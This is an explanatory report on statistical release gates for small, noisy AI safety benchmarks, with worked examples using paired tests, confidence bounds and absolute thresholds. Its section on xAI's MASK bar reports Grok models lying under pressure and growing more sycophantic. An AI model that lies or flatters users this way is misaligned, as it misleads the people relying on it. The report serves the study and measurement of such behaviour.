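# Regression-Based Release Gates for Small, Noisy AI Safety Benchmarks

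## What a release gate on a safety benchmark decides

A safety benchmark for a language model is a set of prompts, many of them attempts to elicit harmful output, and a procedure for marking each response safe or unsafe. A model's safe-response rate is the share of prompts it answers safely. OpenAI uses such a measure, called not_unsafe, in its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A response passes if it contains nothing that the relevant policy disallows.

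Before replacing a model (the incumbent) with a newer version (the candidate), a developer can run both on a safety benchmark and apply a release gate, which is a rule, chosen in advance, for deciding from the results whether to release the candidate. If the candidate fails, the incumbent stays in service. The decision is therefore between two models, and a candidate with known faults may still be the better one.

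The simplest release gate requires a minimum score. A regression-based gate checks whether the candidate does worse than the current model's stored result, called a committed baseline. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working example in a system for training a small language model, though that gate tests the model's abilities, not its safety. A candidate must pass four checks, including one that limits the loss of accuracy on each earlier release's test set to 5 percentage points and one that requires statistical evidence of improvement. A check with no measurement counts as failed.

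Many safety benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of prompts. At that size, chance alone can move a score by several points, and similar-looking gates can lead to opposite release decisions from the same results.

### One comparison on 200 prompts

Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts. The incumbent gives 188 safe responses (94%) and the candidate gives 182 (91%). Both versions pass the same 178 prompts and fail the same 8. Of the other 14, the candidate fails 10 that the incumbent passed and passes 4 that the incumbent failed. The score falls 3 points, and unsafe responses rise from 12 to 18.

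Both percentages are exact for these prompts, but they are only estimates of how the two models behave. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. The developer wants to know the average score over that population, but a different 200 prompts from the same source would have given a somewhat different score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short summary of Miller's paper, calls this the "luck of the draw".

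Treating the prompts as a random draw is an idealisation. OpenAI built the prompts behind its not_unsafe scores around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they represent at best "difficult prompts of this sort", not ordinary traffic. The error from sampling prompts would still matter to most developers, because users will send prompts other than these 200. A developer who cared only about these 200 could ignore it.

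Even with the prompts held constant, a second run can give a different score, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and calls the luck of the draw data noise. The supplementary data of *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) include a small demonstration. In one family of flawed test items, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 17 of 18 on the first run, which happens to be the incumbent's 94%, and 16 on the second. The totals differ by one, but three individual verdicts changed. Some of the 14 changed prompts in the worked example could likewise have appeared if the developer had simply run the incumbent twice. (Grading errors and changes in test settings add further noise.)

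### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and its true value. For a pass-or-fail score $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, each result has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ prompts divides the variance by $n$, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{200}} \approx 0.017.$$

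The incumbent's standard error is thus 1.7 points. The same formula gives 2.0 points for the candidate.

A gate that compares the two versions needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. Both versions answered the same prompts. If they had answered separate sets, their variances would add, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{1.7^2 + 2.0^2}$, or about 2.6 points. Wang compares this to an exam, where a 10-point lead is stronger evidence if both students took the same paper, because a student who took last year's paper may have had easier questions.

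A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working prompt by prompt. Score each prompt as $-1$ if it went from pass to fail, $+1$ if it went from fail to pass, and 0 if nothing changed. The average over the 200 prompts is $(4-10)/200$, or $-0.03$, the same 3-point drop as before. The average of the squares is $14/200 = 0.07$, so the variance is $0.07 - 0.03^2 = 0.0691$, and

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0691}{200}} \approx 0.019.$$

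That is about 1.9 points instead of 2.6, from the same responses. The figure is smaller because both versions tend to fail on the same prompts. In the example, the correlation between their results is about 0.5, in the middle of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that Anthropic reports between frontier models on popular benchmarks. It is also close to what Wang's rule of thumb implies. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one score. An outsider who has only published totals can use that rule. A developer can calculate the paired standard error directly if the committed baseline includes the incumbent's result on every prompt, not just the overall score of 94%.

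### What the 14 changed prompts show

Statisticians call a prompt discordant when one version passes it and the other fails. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail data, uses only the discordant prompts. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls a change for the better a fix and a change for the worse a break. The candidate has 4 fixes and 10 breaks.

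If the two versions were equally safe, each discordant prompt would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact one-sided test is then the chance of 4 or fewer heads in 14 tosses:

$$p = \frac{1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1001}{2^{14}} = \frac{1471}{16384} \approx 0.09.$$

So a split at least this unfavourable would occur in about one in eleven comparisons between equally safe versions, or about 9% of them. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the developer has not detected a decline.

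The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its behaviour in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and found that, at a nominal 5%, its false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here that version gives 0.059, so the conclusion is the same, but the result is fragile, because the exact test would have given 0.029 if one of the four fixes had been a break.

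The choice of statistical test can change the outcome of a close comparison, even on a large benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that score 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The approximate form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 for the difference, and the exact form gives 0.054. A developer who chooses the test after seeing the data can therefore choose whether the difference counts as significant at the 0.05 level.

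Some differences are clear without a p-value. On *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, Qwen3.8-27B showed no compromise on 310 task combinations where its predecessor had been compromised at least once, and only 5 combinations went the other way. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the counts were 227 and 7. But the total number of discordant prompts is a poor guide by itself. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) examined 715 pairs of original and updated models, mostly text and image classifiers, and found that the rate of disagreement does not rank updates by harm. An update with 7 fixes and 7 breaks would have changed as many verdicts as this candidate but left the score unchanged.

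### Four rules, one set of results

A p-value is awkward for a gate that allows some decline, because it only tests against no change at all. A one-sided confidence bound is more flexible. To get a 95% lower bound, the developer takes the measured difference and subtracts 1.645 standard errors:

$$-3.0 - 1.645 \times 1.86 \approx -6.1 \text{ points}.$$

The data are reasonably consistent with a true decline of up to 6.1 points, but a larger decline would make the observed result surprising. The 95% means that if the developer repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh prompts, about 95 in 100 of the lower bounds would lie below the true difference. It does not mean that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being right, a misreading of confidence intervals that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes as common. Adding the margin instead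 of subtracting it gives an upper bound of about +0.1 points.

A developer might plausibly have adopted any of these four gates. The last two use a margin of 5 points, which is the largest true decline the developer is willing to accept.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: score at least 90% | 91% is above 90% | Release |
| Tolerance: score no more than 5 points down | 3 is less than 5 | Release |
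| Detected drop: block if the upper bound is below −5 | +0.1 is above −5 | Release |
| Non-inferiority: release if the lower bound is above −5 | −6.1 is below −5 | Hold back |

The bounds rest on a normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues would object to. In their simulations of single scores on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and if a model passes every prompt, the interval has zero width. This is a good objection when the score is 94% and there are 14 discordant prompts. But a wider interval would not help this candidate, because the lower bound would be further below −5 and the upper bound further above −5.

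The detected-drop and non-inferiority rules use the same data, margin and confidence level, but they lead to different decisions when the data are inconclusive. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) point out in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that greater uncertainty makes a detected-drop rule easier to pass and a non-inferiority rule harder to pass. With 20 prompts instead of 200, almost any candidate would pass a detected-drop gate and almost none would pass a non-inferiority gate.

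A real evaluation can also pass on the measured difference but fail on the confidence bound. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of a control method for AI agents on three model families. The acceptance rule was that the success rate fall by no more than 2 points, and all three met it on the measured difference. Under the stricter rule that the lower 95% bound stay above −2 points, Qwen and DeepSeek passed, but Kimi failed with a bound of −5 points.

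Safety reports often treat two models as equal when no drop has been detected. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol performs "comparably" to the previous production model in all but two categories of disallowed content, and explained "comparably" as "no statistically significant difference". By that standard, the candidate in the worked example is also comparable to the incumbent, even though it gave 50% more unsafe responses.

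The opposite mistake is to read a failed non-inferiority test as proof of harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026) describes six variants of an agent experiment on the same 15 tasks. Four failed to establish non-inferiority at a 10-point margin only because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper rightly describes this as a lack of statistical power, not evidence of harm.

### False blocks and false releases

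A gate can make two errors: a false block, which holds back a candidate whose true decline is within the margin, and a false release, which lets through a candidate whose true decline exceeds it. Nobody can tell from the 200 prompts whether a given verdict is wrong. If the true decline in the example is 3 points, the non-inferiority rule has produced a false block. If it is 6 points, the tolerance and detected-drop rules have each produced a false release.

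The developer can work out beforehand how often each rule would err. The table below gives the chance of release for three possible true declines, assuming the paired standard error stays at 1.9 points.

| True decline | Tolerance of 5 | Detected drop, margin 5 | Non-inferiority, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | over 99% | over 99% | 85% |
| 3 points | 86% | over 99% | 28% |
| 6 points | 30% | 87% | 1% |

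On a benchmark of this size, the detected-drop rule produces almost no false blocks, but it releases most candidates that are 6 points worse. The non-inferiority rule stops nearly all of those but also blocks about one unchanged candidate in seven. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues showed the same pattern with 512 observations and a true decline just beyond the permitted one. The harmful candidate passed 41% of the time under a plain tolerance, 93% under a detected-drop rule and 3% under an exact non-inferiority test.

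Factory inspection has long had names for these errors. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk, after the party who suffers. These names mostly fit release gates, but either error can harm both parties. A false release can harm users and anyone whom an unsafe response helps to injure, and it also hurts the developer if it has to withdraw the model. A false block delays the developer and costs it money, but users also lose out when the candidate was better in other respects, perhaps including its safety on other benchmarks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI agents, acknowledges that stricter gates can delay beneficial updates, and suggests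 strict gates for high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants.

### Tolerance and margin

Developers often write a gate as "no more than 5 points down" and call the 5 points a noise tolerance. That phrase can cover an allowance for chance, so that an unlucky draw of prompts does not block a candidate that is just as safe. It can also cover acceptance of some real decline, perhaps because the candidate is better elsewhere. This report uses "tolerance" for the drop in the *measured* score that a gate allows, and "margin" for the largest *true* decline that the developer will accept.

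In the worked example, the allowance for chance is 1.645 standard errors, or about 3.1 points. A developer who accepts no real decline, and wants to block an equally safe candidate only one time in twenty, therefore needs a tolerance of about 3 points, and 5 is too generous. A developer who accepts a real decline of up to 5 points can either add the allowance to that margin or subtract it. Adding it gives the detected-drop rule, which in effect tolerates a measured drop of about 8 points. Subtracting it gives the non-inferiority rule, which tolerates a little under 2. Under a plain 5-point tolerance, without the allowance, a candidate whose true decline is exactly 5 points has roughly an even chance of release.

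More data would also shrink the allowance for chance but not the margin. With 2,000 prompts and the same proportions, the allowance would fall from 3.1 points to about 1. The margin would stay at 5 points because it reflects a judgement about harm. That judgement is easy to get wrong at high scores, where a fall from 94% to 89% nearly doubles the number of unsafe responses, from 6 to 11 per hundred prompts.

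People who design release gates hold three main views about which rule to use. Some think the candidate should clear a fixed threshold, because the danger to users depends on how often the model fails, not on how often its predecessor did. Others think the developer should block a candidate only after detecting a drop from a committed baseline, so that noise does not hold up sound releases. The most demanding view is that the developer should keep the incumbent unless there is good evidence that the candidate is no worse than the margin allows.

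## The case for an absolute pass threshold

The argument for an absolute threshold starts from harm. The number of unsafe responses users receive is the unsafe rate multiplied by the number of requests, regardless of the previous version's rate. On a million prompts as hard as those in the worked example, a model with a safe-response rate of 94% would give about 60,000 unsafe responses. A candidate that raised the safe-response rate from 60% to 80% would pass any regression-based gate but still give about 200,000 unsafe responses.

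Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when a system is used heavily. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let AI agents act without human approval, gives figures for a failure rate of 0.5% per action. Over 1,000 unattended actions, the operator should expect 5 failures and has a 99.3% chance of at least one. A developer can set a pass threshold by working backwards from the number of failures it will accept. If it expects a million risky requests and will accept at most 1,000 unsafe responses, the threshold is an unsafe response rate of 0.1%.

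An absolute threshold doesn't depend on an incumbent, which a developer's first model lacks and which may be a poor standard for a later model. A regression-based gate can also let safety decline over several releases. If it allows a 3-point drop and every release becomes the baseline for the next, the safe-response rate can fall from 94% to 82% in four releases. A 90% bar would block the second of those releases, at 88%. A published bar is also easy for outsiders to check because they need only the score and the bar, whereas for a regression-based gate they need the incumbent's result under the same test settings, and preferably its result on every prompt.

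*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both absolute and relative standards. Its top grade requires that no more than 0.1% of a system's responses violate the benchmark's rules. The lower grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, and "Very Good" means at most half the reference system's violation rate. A system could earn that grade with a 2% violation rate if the reference system's rate were 4%, or with 4% if the reference system's rate were 8%.

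### Comparing a noisy score with a bar

The candidate in the worked example scored 91% and so passed a floor of 90%. But a model with a true rate of 89% would score 91% or more on 200 prompts about one time in five. A developer who wants evidence that the true rate is above the bar should compare the confidence bound with it, not the score:

$$91 - 1.645 \times 2.0 \approx 87.7\%, \qquad 94 - 1.645 \times 1.7 \approx 91.2\%.$$

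The incumbent clears the 90% floor under this rule and the candidate does not. An exact binomial calculation gives slightly lower bounds but the same results. Under those bounds, a model can fail at most 12 of the 200 prompts and still pass, and the incumbent failed exactly 12.

On a small benchmark, this protection causes many false alarms. A model with a true rate of 94%, 4 points above the bar, would pass the stricter gate only about 58% of the time. The developer can build a model that is well above the bar, use more prompts or accept the false alarms.

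A candidate can also fail to show that it meets the threshold without being shown to fall below it. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes a test of a small language model whose proposals an external program must accept before release. Its decision rule, fixed in advance, compares exact upper and lower bounds on the error rate with a threshold and allows three outcomes, so that a small number of cases does not automatically count as success or failure. In the worked example, such a rule would return "undecided" because the threshold lies between the bounds on the candidate's safe-response rate, 87.7% and 94.3%. A release gate must still decide what to do with an undecided result, and if the threshold is meant to protect users, the natural choice is to hold the candidate back until testing on more prompts settles the matter.

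### What a clean result can establish

The normal approximation is no use when a model passes every prompt, but the exact calculation is simple. If the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in $N$ prompts is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N} = 0.05, \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015.$$

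A perfect score on 200 prompts therefore leaves open a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Since $-\ln(0.05)$ is close to 3, the bound is roughly $3/N$, which is known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983.

| Prompts, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
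| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The top row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, where an agent had needed ten clean approvals before it could act alone. The paper acknowledges that ten "was chosen rather than derived".

One failure in 200 prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.5% to 2.35%. A developer who sees one failure needs about 4,700 prompts, not 3,000, to bound the rate below 0.1%. The prompts also have to be close to independent. Rewording each of 200 prompts fifteen times would produce 3,000 prompts, but they would carry less information than 3,000 separate ones.

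Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about a model's harm rate. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a model with a 1% harm rate is only about 7% as likely to get a clean result as a model with a 0.5% rate, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. But a model with a 0.1% rate is 77% as likely to get one as a model with a 0.05% rate, so a clean result is very weak evidence for the lower rate. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms and orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

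Developers can improve the test instead of adding prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. The success rates are invented, and a developer would have to establish them for a real campaign, but the calculation shows why improving the test may matter more than lengthening it when the threshold is low.

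### xAI's bar on dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published an unusually clear bar. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) gave its criterion for accepting loss-of-control risk at deployment as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". It also set a limit of 1 in 20 on the share of restricted biology and chemistry queries that a model answers. It named sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, as something it might measure, but set no bar for it.

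MASK is a benchmark of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, asks separately what the model believes, and compares the answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Grok 4 scored 0.43 and passed.

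Grok 4.1 followed in November. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version that reasons before answering, called Thinking, scored 0.49, and the version that answers directly scored 0.46. Both passed because they were below 0.50, although both scored worse than Grok 4. The card does not mention the 0.50 bar. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies. That may be true relative to the same model without the training, but the card's table shows a higher rate than Grok 4's.

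The rise from 0.43 to 0.49 is too large to put down comfortably to the draw of questions. Treating the two results as independent samples,

$$\frac{0.49 - 0.43}{\sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{1000} + \frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}}} \approx \frac{0.06}{0.022} \approx 2.7.$$

A rise of 2.7 standard errors or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 comparisons between equally honest models. A paired comparison would probably strengthen the evidence. By Wang's rule of thumb, its standard error would be about 0.016, making the rise nearly 4 standard errors. The test does not identify the cause of the rise. Grok 4 was tested with an instruction to be honest in its system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request). For Grok 4.1, xAI relied on training instead and tested the model with its production prompt. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, though users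 receive the model and the prompt together.

The evidence that Grok 4.1 Thinking was below the 0.50 bar was weaker than the evidence that it had declined. The 95% interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.46 to 0.52, which includes 0.50. Under the stricter rule, the one-sided upper bound must be below 0.50. The table below applies that rule to the models xAI released in the months after publishing the framework, with Grok 4 for comparison.

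| Model | MASK dishonesty | 95% upper bound | Score below 0.50 | Bound below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.43 | 0.456 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0.719 | 0.742 | No | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.47 | 0.496 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 0.63 | 0.655 | No | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 0.49 | 0.516 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 0.46 | 0.486 | Yes | Yes |

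Grok Code Fast 1 missed the bar by a wide margin, and xAI released it anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, explains that the company built the model for coding agents and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The framework's criterion has no exception for coding models, and the same card acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives two scores for Grok 4 Fast, one on each side of the bar.

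These cases reflect badly on xAI, but they are fairly good support for the argument that outsiders can check a public number. Anyone could compare 71.9% with the threshold of 1 in 2. A published threshold lets outsiders see when a company departs from it, even though publishing it doesn't ensure compliance.

Sycophancy rose more sharply than dishonesty. On a test that Anthropic developed, in which a user suggests a wrong answer, Grok 4 scored 0.07, and Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 in Thinking mode and 0.23 without it. The card sets no pass threshold, so no score could have failed. It also omits the number of questions, so a standard error can't be calculated, but a rate that roughly triples deserves an explanation. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* offered the plausible guess that xAI's push for emotional intelligence might have made the model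 more eager to please.

xAI kept the number for a while. In the framework's successor, dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the 1-in-2 criterion word for word, six weeks after Grok 4.1 had come within a point of it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports a much better 0.27 on a modified version of MASK. It does not cite the bar. Instead, xAI judged that with safeguards the model did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models", which is a regression standard without a number.

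The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains no MASK criterion. xAI (2026) now requires an evaluation before public release and a finding that each identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Its acceptance criteria include a "margin of security", and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The published document gives no figure for either. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* refers to scores below the framework's "safety thresholds", but outsiders have no published thresholds to compare those scores with.

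### Objections to a fixed bar

xAI never explained why 1 in 2 marks acceptable risk and 1 in 5 does not. That is partly a fault of one company, but it also reflects a general difficulty. A bar derived from harm, like the 0.1% above, refers to the failure rate in use. A benchmark measures the failure rate on selected prompts, under particular settings, with a particular grader. Kaur lists several things besides the model that affect a measured harm rate, including how testers elicit the behaviour and how they score it.

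These effects can be large. Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate on MASK was 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without. When xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully, the rates fell to 0.21 and 0.54. The same model would therefore pass in two of these four setups and fail in the other two. Scores also depend on the grading rules, and SpaceXAI has since stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. If nobody knows how MASK scores relate to lies told to real users, a pass at 0.49 is little evidence that a model is honest with them.

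Defenders of an absolute threshold can answer that a regression-based gate has much the same problem. A 5-point margin on an uncalibrated benchmark is no easier to justify than a 90% floor, because nobody knows how much real harm 5 points represent. This reply is only partly convincing, because if the developer tests both versions in the same way, errors that affect them equally cancel in the comparison, which doesn't happen when one score is compared with a fixed number.

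Developers often base a bar on the scores of earlier versions. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant with five bars, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%. A build that misses a bar waits for human review, and one that scores below 70% of any target is rejected. Earlier runs had a task success rate of about 92% to 95%, and Maiorano set the bar for task success at 80% to leave room for variation. This is a sensible way to catch broken builds, and the gate flagged two for failing to cite evidence. But task success could fall by 12 points without triggering the gate.

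The safety bar also requires more data than it may appear to. Maiorano's test sets contained between 59 and 133 scenarios. Even if all 59 scenarios in the smallest set had tested safety, the assistant would have had to pass every one for the 95% confidence bound to reach the 95% bar.

An absolute threshold can also block an improvement. Suppose the threshold is a 90% safe-response rate, the incumbent's true rate is 85% and the candidate's is 89%. If the threshold applies only to candidates, users keep the less safe model. A defender of the threshold could consistently reply that the incumbent fails too, and that the developer should withdraw it or restrict its use. But few developers can withdraw a product while they work on a replacement.

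An absolute threshold misses declines in models that still pass, but a simpler remedy is to require both the threshold and a regression check. Suppose xAI had kept its 1-in-2 limit on dishonesty and also blocked any detected rise, with no allowance for real decline. At 95% confidence, an unpaired comparison allows about 3.7 points for chance. The check would have blocked Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose dishonesty rate rose 6 points, and passed the Non-Thinking version, whose rate rose 3.

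The combined gate slows releases somewhat because a candidate can fail in two ways. The floor limits how far a series of small declines can go, and the regression check catches a large decline that stays above the floor. The regression check also works when nobody knows where to set the floor. For example, xAI had no sycophancy threshold for Grok 4.1, but it had Grok 4's score of 0.07 for comparison.

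## The case for blocking only a detected drop from a committed baseline

Supporters of this rule expect less of a small benchmark than supporters of a threshold do. A few hundred prompts can show that the latest change broke something, but they cannot establish how often a model will answer unsafely in use, since even a perfect score on 200 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%. Pan's essay on testing AI products, *Eval Differential as Branch Protection*, describes a team that required every change to score at least 0.85. Over six weeks, the average score fell from 0.93 to 0.87 even though every change passed. Pan concludes that teams should treat such a test suite as a regression detector and judge overall quality separately.

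Regressions are easy to detect on a small test set if the incumbent passes nearly every prompt. If five prompts that used to pass now fail, and none that used to fail now pass, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, whether the benchmark has 50 prompts or 5,000. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for regression tests, so that a decline points to a fault. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, but more mature agents may need bigger test sets.

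*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes an extreme case in which testers deliberately removed key safety constraints from a support-ticket system. On two sets of 60 cases, the policy pass rate fell by 97 and 93 points, and the gate blocked the change. A subtler planted fault lowered the rate by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other, and the gate blocked that too. But two points is about one case in 60, so on that measure alone the second block could have been luck.

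Developers who see a gate fail at random learn to rerun it until it passes, or they switch it off. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, simulated a gate that lets the measured score fall by up to 3 points, and tested it on versions with no real change. The gate blocked 40% of them with 20 test cases and 18% with 200. A team that tests 40 changes a week, the pace Pan has in mind, would get about seven false blocks a week with 200 cases. With a 1% false-block rate, it would get one every two or three weeks. The simulation drew the two versions' results independently, so a paired comparison on fixed prompts would produce fewer false blocks.

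Frequent changes also limit how much a developer can spend on each test. Maiorano's marketing assistant went through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. In a training course, Anthropic advises teams to run their tests automatically whenever they edit the instructions that steer a coding agent, and to review any edit that lowers the pass rate before accepting it. Few teams would pay for a 5,000-prompt evaluation of every edit.

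### Why a steady average can hide new failures

The idea comes from ordinary software, where programmers rerun old tests after each change to check that features still work, and one failed regression test normally means a bug. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first continuous integration system for machine learning, which tests each change automatically as it joins the shared code. They wanted strong guarantees, such as accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.9% reliability, from about 2,000 labelled examples per test, ten times the size of the benchmark in the worked example.

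A single failed test means much less for a model, because retraining changes many individual answers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip", which is the same thing as a break. With $B$ breaks and $F$ fixes on $N$ prompts,

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{B}{N}, \qquad \text{change in score} = \frac{F - B}{N}.$$

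The candidate in the worked example has a negative flip rate of 10/200, or 5%, but its score fell only 3 points because it also had 4 fixes. With 10 fixes, the score would not have changed, even though 10 prompts would still have newly failed.

Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If fixes and breaks were equally common, about 5.2% of the images newly failed. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same with language models. Changing only the random seed left average accuracy at recognising paraphrases at 86.03%, but 4.17% of cases newly failed.

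A gate that blocked on any new failure would therefore block almost every release. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), on AI agents in credit processing, allows at most 0.5% of the cases that the deployed version handles correctly to go wrong. The paper explains that a limit of zero would be impossible to satisfy, because random variation can turn a correct answer wrong after any change that affects the output. On a small benchmark, 0.5% is hardly more lenient than zero. The incumbent in the worked example passed 188 prompts, and 0.5% of 188 is less than one, so the limit would allow no new failures.

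New failures are more worrying when they cluster. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) reports a 2023 study that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. The study ran four prompts on two datasets and treated every pair among five models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons, including 33 where it fell by more than 5%. Even when accuracy rose, at least one previously correct answer nearly always became wrong. On a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the new failures involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

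In 63.8% of these failures, the model gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated the question, so run-to-run noise does not explain most of them. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should test slices of the data, because single answers change too often to be useful as tests and an overall average hides where the failures are.

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) automates a check of this kind for small text classifiers. It makes edits with a predictable effect, such as adding spaces, which should leave the classification unchanged. It then compares a new version with the stored results of the accepted version, using only the examples that both classify correctly before the edit. In 81 comparisons it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of matched examples that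 passed the added-spaces test fell from 69% to 45%. That comparison covered 7,513 examples, too many for chance to plausibly explain the drop. However, Alteron uses a fixed threshold instead of a significance test, so its results would be much less reliable in its quick mode, which uses only a small sample.

### What the baseline file records

A developer can attribute a drop to the new model only if nothing else has changed. The developer therefore commits the current model's results, and the conditions that produced them, to version control, which keeps every revision of a project's files with its author and date.

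| Item in the file | Why the comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Verdict on each prompt, preferably with the response | Allows a paired comparison and shows which prompts broke |
| Model version and system prompt | A change in either can alter the score |
| Benchmark version and a hash of its files | Shows whether anyone has edited the prompts |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | Different settings can give different scores |
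| Grader version, instructions and pass mark | A stricter grader can make an unchanged model look less safe |
| Date | A hosted model or grader can change without notice |

(A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does.) GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a similar practice for a system that looks for leaked passwords and keys in code. The team recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and configuration of every run, and changed one major variable at a time. Sampling settings are easy to overlook. *Eval-as-Code* (2026) points out that a team using a temperature of 0.2 one day and 0.0 the next has two different metrics with the same name. (Temperature controls how random a model's responses are.)

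xAI's comparison of Grok 4 with Grok 4.1 lacked this discipline, since the system prompt changed along with the model. A complete baseline file would not have prevented that, but it would have made the mismatch obvious before anyone compared the scores.

### From a candidate to a verdict

The developer first runs the candidate under the recorded settings. If the run fails, the candidate should not pass. *Eval-as-Code* describes a less careful practice, in which the evaluation doesn't run before a morning release and somebody approves the release based on last week's score.

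A program then matches the two sets of results prompt by prompt and splits them into slices. Suppose 40 of the 200 prompts in the worked example concern self-harm, and 8 of the candidate's 10 breaks and none of its fixes fall there, a 20-point drop in that slice. A gate that tested only the total would miss this drop, because the p-value over the whole benchmark is still 0.09. In the self-harm slice, the p-value is $1/2^8$, or about 0.004.

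Slices can also be too small. Pan mentions one with nine examples, where any noise looks like a regression, and suggests reporting such slices without letting them block anything.

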